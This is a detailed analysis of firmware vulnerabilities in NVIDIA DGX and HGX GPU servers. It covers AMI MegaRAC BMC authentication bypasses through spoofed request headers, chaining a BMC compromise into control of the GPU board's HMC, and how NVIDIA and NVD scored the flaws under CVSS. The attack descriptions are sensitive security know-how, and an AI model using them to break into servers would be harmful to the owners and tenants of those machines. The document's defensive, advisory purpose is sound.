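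CVSS counts 9.0 and above as critical, so this one judgement decides whether the flaw falls in the top category.

### Seven bulletins

NVIDIA disclosed flaws in DGX firmware in seven bulletins between December 2022 and February 2024. Most cover both BMC flaws and flaws in the host's BIOS, which NVIDIA calls the SBIOS. The table separates the two using each flaw's description. It covers flaws with NVIDIA's own CVE numbers and leaves out those that AMI and Intel reported. The dates come from NVIDIA's list of bulletins.

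| Bulletin | Systems | BMC flaws | BIOS flaws | Top BMC score | Access needed for the top BMC flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5435, December 19, 2022 | DGX A100, DGX Station A100 | 15 | 5 | 8.4 | Local, no account |
| 5449, March 23, 2023 | DGX-2, DGX A100, DGX Station A100 | 7 | 6 | 7.8 | Local, ordinary account |
| 5458, April 19, 2023 | DGX-1 | At least 1 | At most 5 | Whole bulletin rated high | Not given in NVIDIA's list |
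| 5461, June 30, 2023 | DGX A100, DGX A800 | 0 | 2 | None | None |
| 5473, August 28, 2023 | DGX H100 | 15 | 0 | 8.8 | Adjacent network, no account |
| 5510, January 11, 2024 | DGX H100, DGX A100 | 6 or 7 | 4 | 9.3 | Network packet, no account |
| 5513, February 8, 2024 | DGX Station A100, DGX Station A800 | 14 | 4 | 8.4, as scored in 2022 | Local, no account |

The BMC column adds up to at least 58, but many flaws appear more than once. All seven flaws listed in March 2023 and all 14 listed in February 2024 had already appeared in December 2022, and the later fixes were for other models. Two of the H100's flaws appeared again in January 2024, this time for the A100 as well. That leaves at least 35 different CVE numbers for BMC flaws, and NVIDIA credits its own team with at least 29 of them.

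All five BIOS flaws in the December 2022 bulletin require high privileges on the host, so an intruder must already control the server's operating system to use them. An intruder who exploits them gains deeper or more lasting control of the server, for instance by rewriting the flash chip. An attacker on the network can exploit eight of the 15 BMC flaws in the same bulletin. Isolating the management network helps against those eight but not against the BIOS flaws.

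The highest-scored flaw in the December bulletin, CVE-2022-42271 at 8.4, is a buffer overflow that requires local access. CVE-2022-42272 matters more for firewall planning because it is a similar overflow that an attacker can reach over the network without an account. NVIDIA scored it 8.1 because it considered the attack difficult to carry out. Three other flaws, at 7.2 each, let an administrator inject commands into the BMC's operating system.

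In the March 2023 bulletin, as copied by Vulners, the descriptions do not match the list of fixes. CVE-2022-42289 and CVE-2022-42290, which NVIDIA describes as BMC flaws, are listed beside the BIOS update for the DGX-2. CVE-2023-0201, which it describes as a BIOS flaw, and CVE-2023-0200, which is in a module of AMI's BIOS, are listed beside the BMC update. One firmware package contained both updates, so the error mattered only to owners who installed only one of them.

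For April 2023, NVIDIA's list has six CVE numbers. One is CVE-2023-25505, the flaw in the DGX-1's AMI MegaRAC firmware.

The June 2023 bulletin lists no new BMC flaw with an NVIDIA-assigned CVE number. Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in NVIDIA DGX A100 and DGX A800* (2023) lists two flaws that need local access and rates both low, although NVIDIA rated the bulletin high. One of them, CVE-2023-25521, is a BIOS flaw that lets a local administrator run code. The bulletin also came with a new BMC version, 00.20.04, and Vulners links it to four AMI flaws, including the three that NVIDIA had promised to fix on the DGX A100 by May, so the new version probably contained those fixes.

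The August 2023 bulletin, published 16 days after the DEF CON talk, was the first of the seven to cover the DGX H100. All 15 flaws it lists are in the BMC, and NVIDIA's own team found 14 of them. Together, they affect almost every way of using the controller: its web server, its web pages, IPMI, the remote console, and the REST service that handles requests from other software. An attacker could exploit four of them without an account or local access. One of these, CVE-2023-25529, is another timing leak, this one in the remote console. An attacker who measured timing differences between the BMC's responses could obtain another user's session token, which the BMC uses to identify someone who has already logged in.

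NVIDIA rated only one of the seven bulletins critical, the one from January 2024. At most seven of the eleven flaws in that bulletin are in the BMC. BeyondMachines' *Nvidia releases patches for DGX A100 system* describes all eleven as affecting the BMC, but AhnLab's *NVIDIA (DGX Station A100, DGX Station A800) Products February 2024 Security Update* (2024) places three of them in the BIOS, and Vumetric places a fourth, CVE-2023-31035, there too.

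The three critical flaws are all in the A100's remote console service. Two of them, CVE-2023-31029 and CVE-2023-31030, scored 9.3. In both, an attacker without an account sends the service a specially made network packet, which overflows a buffer and may let the attacker run code on the BMC. The third, CVE-2023-31024, is a similar memory error and scored 9.0. INCIBE's *CVE-2023-31033* (2024) describes a simpler flaw, scored 8.0, in which the BMC did not require authentication for a critical function. An owner who used a strong password would still have been exposed to all four flaws.

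The February 2024 fixes were for the DGX Station A100 and A800, which are office workstations. They came almost 14 months after NVIDIA published the same flaws for the DGX A100. AhnLab's list includes all of the original 15 flaws except CVE-2022-42278, which involves the interface to the IPMI server's memory.

### Why the H100's flaws have two scores

The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) often adds its own CVSS score to a flaw. It lists at least four of the DGX H100's flaws at 9.8. NVIDIA's scores for the same four range from 5.7 to 8.8, all below the critical level.

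INCIBE's *CVE-2023-25528*, *CVE-2023-25533* and *CVE-2023-25534* (all 2023) and Intruder's *CVE-2023-25531* show the higher score. NVIDIA's August 2023 bulletin, which Vulners copied, gives the company's scores and the choices behind them.

CVE-2023-25528 is the easiest to compare, because NVIDIA's and NVD's scores differ in a single choice. The flaw is an overflow in the BMC's web server that an attacker can trigger with a network packet. NVIDIA and NVD agree that the attack is easy, that it needs no account or action by a user, and that all three impacts are high. The impact part is therefore 5.87 in both scores.

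NVIDIA chose Adjacent as the attack vector, which means that the attacker must be on the same local network as the BMC or inside the same restricted zone:

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.62 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 2.84

Base score = 5.87 + 2.84 = 8.71, which rounds up to 8.8

NVD set the attack vector to Network, meaning the attacker can be anywhere with a connection to the BMC, including on the internet. Every metric then has the same value as for the hard-coded credentials of 2020, so the exploitability subscore rises to 3.89 and the overall score to 9.8.

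NVIDIA based its score on the assumption that the customer has followed its advice and put the BMC on a separate network, while NVD assumed that nothing prevents the attacker from reaching the controller. Each assumption can be correct for some DGX H100s, even if they all run the same firmware.

The management network explains much less of the gap for the other three flaws. The fourth column below shows NVIDIA's score recalculated with Network instead of Adjacent and its other choices unchanged.

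| CVE | NVIDIA's assumptions besides an adjacent attacker | NVIDIA's score | With a network attacker | NVD's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2023-25528 | No account; all impacts high | 8.8 | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| CVE-2023-25533 | Administrator account; scope changed; limited effect on availability | 8.3 | 9.0 | 9.8 |
| CVE-2023-25531 | Ordinary account; difficult attack; another user must act; scope changed | 7.6 | 8.0 | 9.8 |
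| CVE-2023-25534 | Administrator account; limited effect on data | 5.7 | 6.0 | 9.8 |

For CVE-2023-25534, assuming the attacker can connect from the open internet adds only 0.3 points to the severity score. Also removing the need for an administrator account raises the score to 8.6, and it reaches 9.8 only when all the impacts are rated high as well. NVIDIA and NVD disagree mainly about whether an attacker needs an administrator account, and much less about the BMC's place on the network.

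NVIDIA's description of the flaw probably caused the disagreement. It says that "an attacker may cause improper input validation" in IPMI but doesn't mention that the attacker must be an administrator, and someone who had only this sentence would have little reason to assume that. OpenCVE's *CVE-2023-25531* (2023) dates that CVE's public record to September 20, 2023 and NVD's score of 9.8 to September 22, so NVD had at most two days to look further. NVD gave all four flaws the same score, although they are in different parts of the BMC and NVIDIA describes their effects differently.

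NVIDIA is more credible on whether an attacker needs an account, since its own team found the flaws and could test them. Its score of 5.7 still looks low, because it rates the effects of CVE-2023-25534 on confidentiality and integrity as low while saying that the flaw may lead to code execution and higher privileges. An intruder who can run code on a BMC can usually read and change a great deal.

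NVIDIA has not been consistent in choosing between the Network and Adjacent attack vectors for BMC flaws. In the December 2022 bulletin, it assigned the Network vector to every BMC flaw that didn't require local access. In August 2023, it assigned the Adjacent vector to every such flaw, although the DGX H100's BMC is no harder to connect to the internet than the A100's. If NVIDIA had kept to its earlier practice, it would itself have given CVE-2023-25528 a 9.8 and rated the bulletin critical. The two bulletins' scores are therefore not directly comparable, and the H100's lower scores don't show that its BMC was safer.

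Researchers who searched for DGX controllers in 2019 found some exposed to the internet, so NVD's assumption is plausible. Even on a well-isolated management network, an intruder who gets into one machine is adjacent to every BMC on that network, and from there the two scores for CVE-2023-25528 describe the same attack.

The scores for CVE-2023-31029, the A100 remote console flaw, are closer because NVIDIA treated scope differently this time. CERT.hr's *CVE-2023-31029* (2024) lists 9.8, with a network attacker and scope unchanged, against NVIDIA's 9.3. No combination of choices with scope unchanged produces exactly 9.3, so NVIDIA must have marked scope as changed, meaning that it counted damage beyond the BMC. It had not done this for any BMC flaw in December 2022. If all three impacts are high, combining NVIDIA's scope with NVD's network attacker gives the maximum score of 10.

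### Why NVIDIA issued its own CVE numbers

A reader of the December 2022 bulletin could easily have missed that AMI wrote the faulty code. NVIDIA describes the 15 flaws as being in the "NVIDIA BMC" and, further down, separately lists flaws that AMI had reported in MegaRAC SP-X. The main clue is that several descriptions mention the "SPX REST API", a name that refers to AMI's product.

NVIDIA wrote in its blog post that its team gave AMI detailed reports so that AMI could write patches and coordinate fixes with its other customers. AMI would issue CVE numbers through its normal process, which takes time. NVIDIA issued its own in parallel so that its customers would learn of the flaws and install fixes sooner.

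The username flaw, for example, has records from both NVIDIA and AMI. AMI's record, as listed by Intruder, has almost the same wording as NVIDIA's CVE-2022-42288, but begins "AMI BMC" instead of "NVIDIA BMC". The score, 5.3, and the ratings used to calculate it are identical. AMI's record lists the affected product as MegaRAC SP-X, including versions from 12.0 up to but not including 12.7.

This was an improvement on 2020, when the public records listed only NVIDIA's servers even though other makers appeared to use the same code. A record for the MegaRAC firmware itself lets owners of other companies' servers find the flaw, if they know their servers run MegaRAC.

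The drawback is that one flaw now has two CVE numbers, and neither description refers to the other. Anyone who counts CVEs will count it twice, and a company that has patched its DGX servers against NVIDIA's number may not realise that AMI's number describes the same flaw in its other machines. Publishing first also carried a risk for those machines, because NVIDIA's bulletin showed attackers which parts of the firmware to examine. NVIDIA's customers had a fix, but owners of other servers may not have had one yet. The descriptions are too brief to serve as instructions, but the team had started with even less information, since it had a copy of the firmware and no source code.

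## AMI flaws in HGX servers from other makers, 2022 to 2025

An HGX server can have a serious BMC flaw that no NVIDIA bulletin lists, because the server's maker supplies the BMC. In 2025, one such flaw let attackers skip the Redfish login on an eight-GPU machine from Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE). AMI had fixed a very similar flaw less than two years earlier.

### A leak of AMI's source code

Both flaws came from research by Eclypsium, a firmware security company, into stolen files that included AMI source code. According to the company's July 2023 post *BMC&C*, its researchers learned in August 2022 that the files, taken in a ransomware attack on the server maker Gigabyte, were online. They stayed on the leak site for more than a year. The criminals had forgotten to link the last part of the archive, but the researchers found it by guessing its file name. They then searched the code for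 flaws in case attackers were doing the same.

The leak made the work easier but was not essential, since NVIDIA's team found flaws in AMI's firmware without the source code.

Eclypsium's *BMC&C* (2022) describes the first five flaws. Three became public in December 2022, and the other two were withheld until January 2023 to give AMI more time to develop mitigations. The most severe, CVE-2022-40259, scored 9.9 and let an attacker run code through Redfish. runZero's *Latest AMI MegaRAC BMC vulnerabilities* notes that the attacker first needed an account, though the lowest level of access was enough. Another flaw, CVE-2022-40242, gave an administrator's command line to anyone who knew a default password. Of the remaining three, one exposed usernames, one let an attacker intercept password resets, and one left password hashes easy to crack.

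### How the BMC came to trust the caller

AMI's firmware had a setting called "No Auth" that let the server's own host send Redfish requests to the BMC over the internal link without a password.

The exception is safe only if the BMC can determine where a request came from. AMI's code relied on HTTP headers, lines of text at the start of a web request that the sender can set to anything. A remote attacker could therefore make a request appear to come from the host, and the BMC would carry it out without a password. Eclypsium disclosed this flaw, CVE-2023-34329, on July 20, 2023.

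The second flaw, CVE-2023-34330, came from a development feature AMI had built in, which let a Redfish user send code to the BMC and run it with full rights. AMI left the feature on by default and allowed its use over the internal link. On its own, the feature mainly helped someone who had already broken into the host. Combined with the false headers, it let a remote attacker with no account run code on the BMC.

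If the maker had shipped a server without the "No Auth" setting, the attacker still needed a BMC account.

Eclypsium scored the login flaw 9.1, the development feature 8.2 and the combination 10. The 9.1 is hard to explain, because it assumes an attacker with administrator rights, and the flaw's whole effect is to make an account unnecessary. If the attacker needs no privileges and the other choices stay the same, the calculation is:

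Impact = 7.52 × (0.915 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.915 − 0.02)¹⁵ = 6.05

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89

Base score = 1.08 × (6.05 + 3.89) = 10.7, which the formula limits to 10

The login flaw alone therefore deserved the maximum score on a server with "No Auth" switched on. AMI fixed both flaws in firmware versions 12.4 and 13.2, according to runZero.

### A similar flaw after the fix

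On March 11, 2025, AMI published CVE-2024-54085, another flaw that lets attackers bypass the same login. Eclypsium's *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain* reports that the 2023 patch fixed the original flaw and that this one is new.

This time the flaw was in how one program on the BMC passed information to another. A web server received each request, added the address at which it had arrived, and passed both to the Redfish program. A caller could put an address in the request in the same form, and the Redfish program could treat it as the one the web server had added. Eclypsium could not determine whether AMI's earlier fix was incomplete or a later change elsewhere had caused the problem. In either case, the BMC was still using text that a caller could influence to decide whether to require a password. A safer design would identify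 the internal link from the network connection itself, or require a password on that link too.

The researchers showed that an attacker could use the flaw to create an administrator account. The attacker could then log in to the web page and use the remote console. A firmware update would stop anyone else from getting in this way but would not necessarily delete an account an attacker had already created. Eclypsium advises owners to watch their logs for new accounts.

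GCVE's *CVE-2024-54085* (2025), a database record that combines entries from AMI and US agencies, lists two ranges of AMI firmware as vulnerable: 12.0 up to but not including 12.7, and 13.0 up to but not including 13.5. Both ranges include the versions with the 2023 fix, so servers patched in 2023 were still exposed to the new flaw.

The published scores differ slightly:

| Who scored it | CVSS version | Assumption | Score |
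|---|---|---|---|
| AMI | 4.0 | Network attacker | 10.0 |
| Eclypsium | 3.1 | Network attacker, scope changed | 10.0 |
| Eclypsium | 3.1 | Adjacent attacker, scope changed | 9.6 |
| NVD | 3.1 | Network attacker, scope unchanged | 9.8 |

For an attack over the network, the NVD and Eclypsium scores differ only in how they rate scope. Putting the BMC on a management network lowers Eclypsium's score by only 0.4 points, because an intruder who reaches that network still needs no password.

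An attacker who controls the host's operating system can also use the flaw over the internal link. This matters for GPU servers that a cloud company rents out whole, since the customer may have full control of the operating system. Eclypsium's *A Historic First* cites the security firm's 2019 demonstration that malicious BMC firmware could stay on a rented server after one customer left and another arrived.

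### The HPE Cray XD670

The XD670 is an HGX server. According to HPE's specifications, it has two Intel processors and either NVIDIA's HGX H100 board or its HGX H200 board, each with eight GPUs. Its BMC, called the "HPE Cray XD Baseboard Management Controller", has Redfish, a remote console, virtual media and a dedicated network port.

The description of the BMC does not mention AMI, so a customer reading the specifications before buying the server would not have learned whose code the BMC ran. AMI's name appears in the title of HPE's security bulletin on the flaw.

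Eclypsium confirmed the flaw on physical XD670 hardware with BMC versions 1.09 and 1.13. It also ran those versions and version 1.17 in an emulator, where it created an administrator account on version 1.17. It reported physical tests on no other model, so the evidence is stronger for this HGX server than for any other machine it named.

HPE fixed the flaw in BMC version 1.19. Cyware's *Critical Vulnerability in HPE Cray Servers Poses Authentication Bypass Threat* (2025) dates that version to January 29, 2025, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2025) dates HPE's advisory to March 11, the day AMI published the flaw. Some owners may have had almost six weeks to install the fix before the flaw became public. However, Eclypsium's account described 1.17 as the latest firmware, so HPE may have built version 1.19 in January and released it later.

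HPE again published an advisory for the XD670 on April 9, with the same fixed version, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *HPE security advisory (AV25-205)* (2025).

Owners who searched for the CVE number could have missed some warnings. The UAE Cyber Security Council's *Critical Vulnerability in HPE Cray XD670 Servers* (2025) lists the correct server and fix but adds a digit to the number, making it CVE-2024-540385. Cyware has the same error.

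A server with HPE's name on it does not necessarily have the flaw, because HPE also makes its own controller, iLO, for its ProLiant servers. When erjimenez (2025) asked on HPE's forum whether two generations of iLO were vulnerable, another user replied that HPE's documents listed the Cray BMC.

### Other makers' servers

Eclypsium also found the flaw in firmware from Asus and ASRock Rack, though with less direct evidence. It ran the firmware of an Asus RS720A-E11-RS24U server in an emulator and examined the code of an ASRock Rack device without running it. It does not describe either as an HGX machine. Lenovo had also released updates by the time The Hacker News (2025) reported the flaw.

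The broadest advisory came from Gigabyte, the company whose stolen files had started the research. Gigabyte's *AMI MegaRAC SPx Redfish Authentication Bypass Vulnerability* (2025), dated April 25, covers all of its servers and motherboards that use either of two BMC chips, the AST2500 and the AST2600. This would include any Gigabyte HGX server with one of those chips, but the advisory names no models. An owner has to know which chip is on the motherboard to find the right version:

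| Gigabyte hardware | Fixed BMC version |
|---|---|
| AST2500 with a VGA port | 12.61.35 |
| AST2500 with a Mini DisplayPort | 12.83.51 |
| AST2500 on an Arm server | 12.61.12 |
| AST2600 | 13.06.01 |

The advisory appeared more than six weeks after the disclosure. During that time, the technical details were public, and Gigabyte's customers may not have known which version they needed.

Lists of AMI's customers are a poor substitute for advisories like these, because a company can buy AMI's firmware for some products and use something else in others. SecurityWeek's *Critical AMI BMC Vulnerability Exposes Servers to Disruption, Takeover* names eleven companies whose products include AMI BMCs, among them Dell and NVIDIA, but only four makers with confirmed vulnerable servers: HPE, Asus, ASRock and Lenovo. The longer list could mislead an owner of Dell's HGX H100 server, because Dell's instructions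 for that server use iDRAC, its own controller.

### Attacks in 2025

On June 25, 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added CVE-2024-54085 to its catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities, which lists flaws that attackers have used against real targets. Eclypsium reports that it was the first BMC flaw in the catalog. Federal agencies had until July 16 to apply the maker's fix or other mitigations, or stop using the product if none were available.

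When Eclypsium disclosed the flaw in March, it knew of no attacks but warned that an exploit would not be hard to write. CISA listed the flaw three and a half months later. The catalog gives only the listing date, so the attacks could have begun at any point before then.

Almost nothing else about them is public. CISA's entry, which GCVE reproduces, does not identify an attacker, a victim or a server model, and it marks use by ransomware groups as "Unknown". No public evidence shows that the attackers broke into a GPU server, but this is weak reassurance, because the catalog entry would be the same whether they attacked an XD670 or an ordinary web server.

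Eclypsium argues that AI data centers are attractive targets because a single training run can cost millions of dollars and take weeks. The argument is reasonable, but the company sells tools for finding vulnerable BMCs, and it gives no example of an attack on an AI data center.

Unpatched servers were still at risk in 2026. In June, GCVE added another report of successful exploitation, again without naming a victim. Its record for October 11 lists an EPSS score of 61%, which only about 1% of flaws exceeded. EPSS is a statistical model that estimates the chance that someone will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days.

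The number of servers that attackers could easily reach is also uncertain. In March 2025, Eclypsium used the search engine Shodan to find about 1,000 potentially vulnerable BMCs on the public internet. It did not count how many were in servers with GPUs, and the search could not find BMCs on private networks.

### Whether DGX systems were affected

The 2023 login flaw affected some of NVIDIA's own machines. NVIDIA's *DGX A100 System Firmware Update Container Version 23.12.1* lists CVE-2023-34329 and CVE-2023-34330 as fixed in BMC version 00.22.05 and all earlier versions as affected. The package's file name is dated November 22, 2023, four months after the disclosure.

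NVIDIA's *DGX Station A100 System Firmware Changes* lists the login flaw, but not the development feature, as fixed in BMC version 2.09.00. The same version fixed two of the flaws from Eclypsium's first report, CVE-2022-26872 and CVE-2022-40258. Its package number, 24.1.1, suggests it was released in January 2024, a year after those two flaws became public. NVIDIA's *DGX-2 System Firmware Changes* lists a different AMI flaw, CVE-2023-37293, under BMC version 01.09.00.

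It is less clear whether any DGX had the 2025 flaw. Eclypsium did not name a DGX among the machines it tested, and GCVE's record lists only products from AMI and the storage company NetApp. However, the record also omits the XD670, which had the flaw, so a product's absence from it does not prove that the product is safe.

NVIDIA's release notes show no quick fix for the DGX A100. *DGX A100 System Firmware Update Container Version 25.5.4*, from May 2025, states that the release has no BMC fixes. It contains BMC version 00.24.02, and systems already on the November 2024 package needed no BMC update, so the firmware was probably at least four months old when AMI published the flaw. If it was vulnerable, DGX A100 owners who installed the May release were still exposed when CISA reported attacks in June.

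NVIDIA's *DGX A100 System Firmware Update Container Version 26.2.1* fixed BMC flaws that AMI had reported, including CVE-2024-45491 and CVE-2024-45492. Owners should check whether its full list of fixes includes CVE-2024-54085, because an NVIDIA version number such as 00.24.02 doesn't show whether the firmware is older than AMI's version 12.7.

The DGX H100 and H200 probably run AMI firmware, but NVIDIA mentions neither login flaw in its list of BMC changes for them up to version 24.07.12. That version is too old for the list to cover the 2025 flaw. Version 24.07.12 added an option to block the direct Redfish path from the operating system to the BMC, which makes it harder for an intruder on the host to reach the controller. NVIDIA does not present the option as a defence against a remote attacker who pretends to be the host.

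Later H100 and H200 releases do not establish whether those systems had the 2025 flaw. *Version 25.10.1* contains no BMC fixes, and *Version 25.12.2* mentions "Enhanced BMC stability", which is too vague to connect with any particular flaw. The DGX A100 is more likely than the H100 and H200 systems to have had the 2025 flaw, because NVIDIA has confirmed that it runs AMI's firmware and had the 2023 version of the problem.

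## Flaws in the controllers on the GPU board, 2025 and 2026

In 2025, NVIDIA disclosed two flaws that let an administrator on a server's BMC become an administrator on the HMC on the GPU board. CVE-2024-0114 affects the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, and CVE-2025-23337 affects the newer GB200, GB300 and B300. An intruder who takes over the BMC should not automatically control the HMC. Between March 2025 and March 2026, NVIDIA also disclosed three less serious flaws in other firmware on the same boards.

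### What control of the HMC adds

A BMC administrator can already update the GPU board and read its sensors, but only through requests that the HMC can reject, as it does with some reset commands. An intruder with administrator rights on the HMC might be able to remove such restrictions. They might also run their own code on the HMC, since NVIDIA lists code execution as a possible result of both flaws.

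Firmware is probably the most valuable target for an intruder on the HMC. Updates for the whole GPU tray go to one destination, so the intruder could try to block an update or replace the firmware on both the GPUs and the NVSwitch chips. On the GB300, whose HMC bundle includes host start-up firmware, the risk may extend beyond the GPUs.

The HMC also supplies much of the information operators have about the GPUs. NVIDIA added GPU information to the BMC's web page in version 23.09.20 of the H100 firmware, and more detailed energy readings in version 24.01.05. An intruder who controlled the HMC could probably falsify this data, for instance to hide that a GPU was working when it should have been idle. Version 24.01.05 also fixed a fault that sometimes left the BMC unable to detect the HMC after the BMC restarted. On older firmware, a missing HMC is therefore not a reliable sign of an attack.

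NVIDIA's public documents do not list what an HMC administrator is allowed to do. They leave open whether an administrator could install GPU firmware that NVIDIA has not signed, read data in the GPUs' memory, or plant code that survives a restart. The H100 release notes mention an "EROT" (external root of trust), a separate chip that verifies firmware before it runs. Such a chip could stop an intruder from installing altered firmware. The notes do not specify which parts of the GPU board it protects, or whether the chip would reject older, signed firmware with known flaws.

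### Two flaws with almost the same description

NVIDIA published CVE-2024-0114 on March 4, 2025, in bulletin 5561, which it rated high. According to GCVE (2025), the company found the flaw internally. It affected four firmware builds for the eight-GPU Hopper board, covering versions 1.3.0 to 1.5.0. UAE Cyber Security Council's *Security Updates* (2025) lists version 1.6.0 and later as fixed.

The official record lists only the HGX board, so an owner who searched for "DGX" would not have found this flaw. The DGX H100 and H200 also have an HMC, so they were probably vulnerable too.

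CVE-2025-23337 followed in bulletin 5692, which Vulners dates to September 16, 2025. This time NVIDIA named both DGX and HGX systems. GCVE (2025) lists the affected firmware as GB200 version 1.2, GB300 version 0.8 and B300 version 0.6. The GB300 entry is labeled "dev drop", which suggests a development build, and the B300's low version number suggests the same. If so, NVIDIA may have fixed both systems before many customers were using them. The GB200 version looks like an ordinary release.

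Both records list exact versions and mark all others as unaffected. A scanner that follows them literally would pass a Hopper board with firmware older than 1.3.0. That firmware may be safe, or NVIDIA may not have tested it.

Apart from the product names, NVIDIA described the two flaws in nearly identical words. It also put both in the weakness category CWE-1244, which NVD's *CVE-2024-0114 Detail* (2025) lists as "Internal Asset Exposed to Unsafe Debug Access Level or State". This category covers products that allow too much access through debug interfaces, which engineers use to inspect and control hardware during development. The HMC may therefore have left the BMC with access meant for NVIDIA's engineers. NVIDIA has not publicly identified the interface or explained how either flaw works.

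The barrier between the two controllers failed in more than one generation. The second disclosure came six months after the first, so NVIDIA already knew that this was a weak point. The second flaw doesn't show that the Hopper fix was incomplete, because it is in firmware for different systems. NVIDIA may have carried the faulty code into the newer firmware before it found the Hopper flaw, or its engineers may have made a similar mistake in new code. Public information isn't enough to determine which happened, because the source of the second discovery is listed as unknown and NVIDIA has not stated publicly which firmware family the Hopper HMC runs.

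The eight-GPU B200 belongs to the same Blackwell generation as the GB200 but appears in neither record. It may have had a fix from the start, but its absence is weak evidence that it was safe, because the second record misspells HGX as "HGC" and includes HGX systems in the entry for DGX.

### Why one flaw scored 8.1 and the other 6.7

NVIDIA scored CVE-2024-0114 at 8.1, which is high, and CVE-2025-23337 at 6.7, which is medium. It made the same choices for how an attacker reaches each flaw: local access, an easy attack, an administrator account, and no action by another user. It also rated the effects on integrity and availability as high for both. The scores differ because of two other choices:

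| | CVE-2024-0114 | CVE-2025-23337 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Changed | Unchanged |
| Effect on confidentiality | Low | High |

For the Hopper flaw, the calculation is:

ISS = 1 − (1 − 0.22) × (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.56) = 0.849

Impact = 7.52 × (0.849 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.849 − 0.02)¹⁵ = 5.97

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.55 × 0.77 × 0.50 × 0.85 = 1.48

Base score = 1.08 × (5.97 + 1.48) = 8.05, which rounds up to 8.1

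For the later flaw, it is:

ISS = 1 − (1 − 0.56)³ = 0.915

Impact = 6.42 × 0.915 = 5.87

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.55 × 0.77 × 0.27 × 0.85 = 0.80

Base score = 5.87 + 0.80 = 6.67, which rounds up to 6.7

Changing one choice at a time separates the two effects:

| | Scope unchanged | Scope changed |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality low | 6.3 | 8.1 (CVE-2024-0114) |
| Confidentiality high | 6.7 (CVE-2025-23337) | 8.2 |

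The scope rating changes these scores by 1.5 to 1.8 points, and the confidentiality rating by at most 0.4. The confidentiality ratings also narrow the gap, since NVIDIA gave the worse rating to the flaw with the lower score. If NVIDIA had marked scope as changed for both flaws, the later one would have scored 8.2, slightly higher than the earlier one. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-47626* (2026) lists an 8.2 for a flaw with this combination of ratings in the system firmware of the DGX Spark, NVIDIA's small desktop computer.

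Most of the increase comes from the larger weight that CVSS gives to an administrator account when scope changes, and from the final multiplication by 1.08. The impact part of the formula rises only from 5.87 to 6.05.

The faulty component is the HMC, so scope changes only if the attack damages something beyond it. Starting the attack from the BMC doesn't affect this. Scorers will mark scope as changed if they count damage to the GPUs and switches and regard them as separate from the HMC, and as unchanged if they count only damage to the HMC.

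NVIDIA has not explained why it gave the two flaws different scopes. "Unchanged" is defensible because the HMC already has authority over the parts it manages. "Changed" seems closer to the practical risk, because an intruder would usually want the HMC for what it controls. Since the two flaws have the same description, they should probably have the same scope.

The difference could affect how quickly owners install the fix, since many organisations give high-rated flaws an earlier deadline than medium ones. In the notes it added to the two records, however, CISA rated the technical impact of both flaws as "total", its term for complete control of the faulty component, and recorded no exploitation of either.

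NVD has not published its own scores for these flaws. OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-0114* (2025) lists NVD's status for the Hopper flaw as "Deferred", and GCVE shows the later one as awaiting analysis. NVD might well have disagreed with NVIDIA. In NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for NVIDIA Corporation as of 07/17/2026* (2026), NVIDIA's choices matched NVD's 77.5% of the time (248 out of 320). For one flaw, NVD replaced NVIDIA's Adjacent attack vector with Network because its analyst lacked information. This supports the view that sparse descriptions caused some of the disagreement over the DGX H100 in 2023.

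### Combining an HMC flaw with a BMC flaw

Both HMC scores are based on an attacker who already has administrator access to the BMC. NVIDIA's researchers had shown several ways to gain that access on AMI firmware. AMI published an easier one, the login flaw CVE-2024-54085, on March 11, 2025, a week after NVIDIA published the Hopper flaw.

The HPE Cray XD670, which carries a Hopper board, could have had both flaws. If a server ran version 1.5.0 of the GPU board firmware and BMC firmware older than version 1.19, an attacker with no password could in principle have created a BMC administrator account and used it to take over the HMC. Nobody has published a demonstration of the whole chain.

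Neither HMC score reflects this combination. If the attacker needed no account and NVIDIA's other scoring choices stayed the same, the Hopper flaw would score 9.2 and the later one 8.4.

Owners needed a fix from HPE for the BMC and one from NVIDIA for the HMC. Installing only the BMC fix would have stopped intruders from entering through the login flaw, but would not necessarily have removed one who had already reached the HMC. New BMC flaws can let intruders reach the HMC again. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers* reported that runZero had disclosed more than a dozen BMC flaws in products from HPE, Dell, Lenovo and others.

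In May 2026, the EPSS model estimated a 0.006% chance that the Hopper flaw would be exploited within 30 days and a 0.024% chance for the later one, compared with 61% for AMI's login flaw that October. Attackers are less likely to try a flaw if they first need a second flaw or a stolen password, but these estimates are a poor guide to what a determined attacker will do to reach one particular company's GPUs.

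### What a cloud tenant could reach

Cloud companies rent GPUs to customers, called tenants, who should not be able to affect the provider's equipment or one another. Of the five flaws on these boards, NVIDIA described only CVE-2024-0141 as exploitable by someone with tenant-level access to a GPU.

| CVE | Location | Score | What the attacker needs | Within a tenant's reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
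| CVE-2024-0141 | GPU firmware, Hopper | 6.8 | Tenant-level access to a GPU | Yes |
| CVE-2025-23301 | GPU firmware, Hopper and Blackwell | 4.2 | Local access and an ordinary account | Probably |
| CVE-2025-33242 | CX8 microcontroller, B300 | 5.9 | Network access and high privileges | Probably not |
| CVE-2024-0114 | HMC, Hopper | 8.1 | Administrator rights on the BMC | Only through the BMC |
| CVE-2025-23337 | HMC, GB200, GB300 and B300 | 6.7 | Administrator rights on the BMC | Only through the BMC |

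CVE-2024-0141 is a flaw in the VBIOS, the firmware that prepares a GPU for use. According to the UAE Cyber Security Council, a tenant could write to an "unsupported registry" and cause a denial of service. "Registry" probably means a hardware register, a small store inside the chip that holds a setting. A tenant who crashes a GPU that only they are using mainly harms themselves. The harm is greater if the GPU stays unusable for the next customer or the crash disrupts other GPUs on the board, but NVIDIA did not say whether either can happen.

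NVIDIA fixed this flaw and CVE-2024-0114 in version 1.6.0. The heise article *Various attacks on Nvidia's Hopper AI architecture conceivable* reported no known attacks on either flaw, but gave the wrong year in both CVE numbers.

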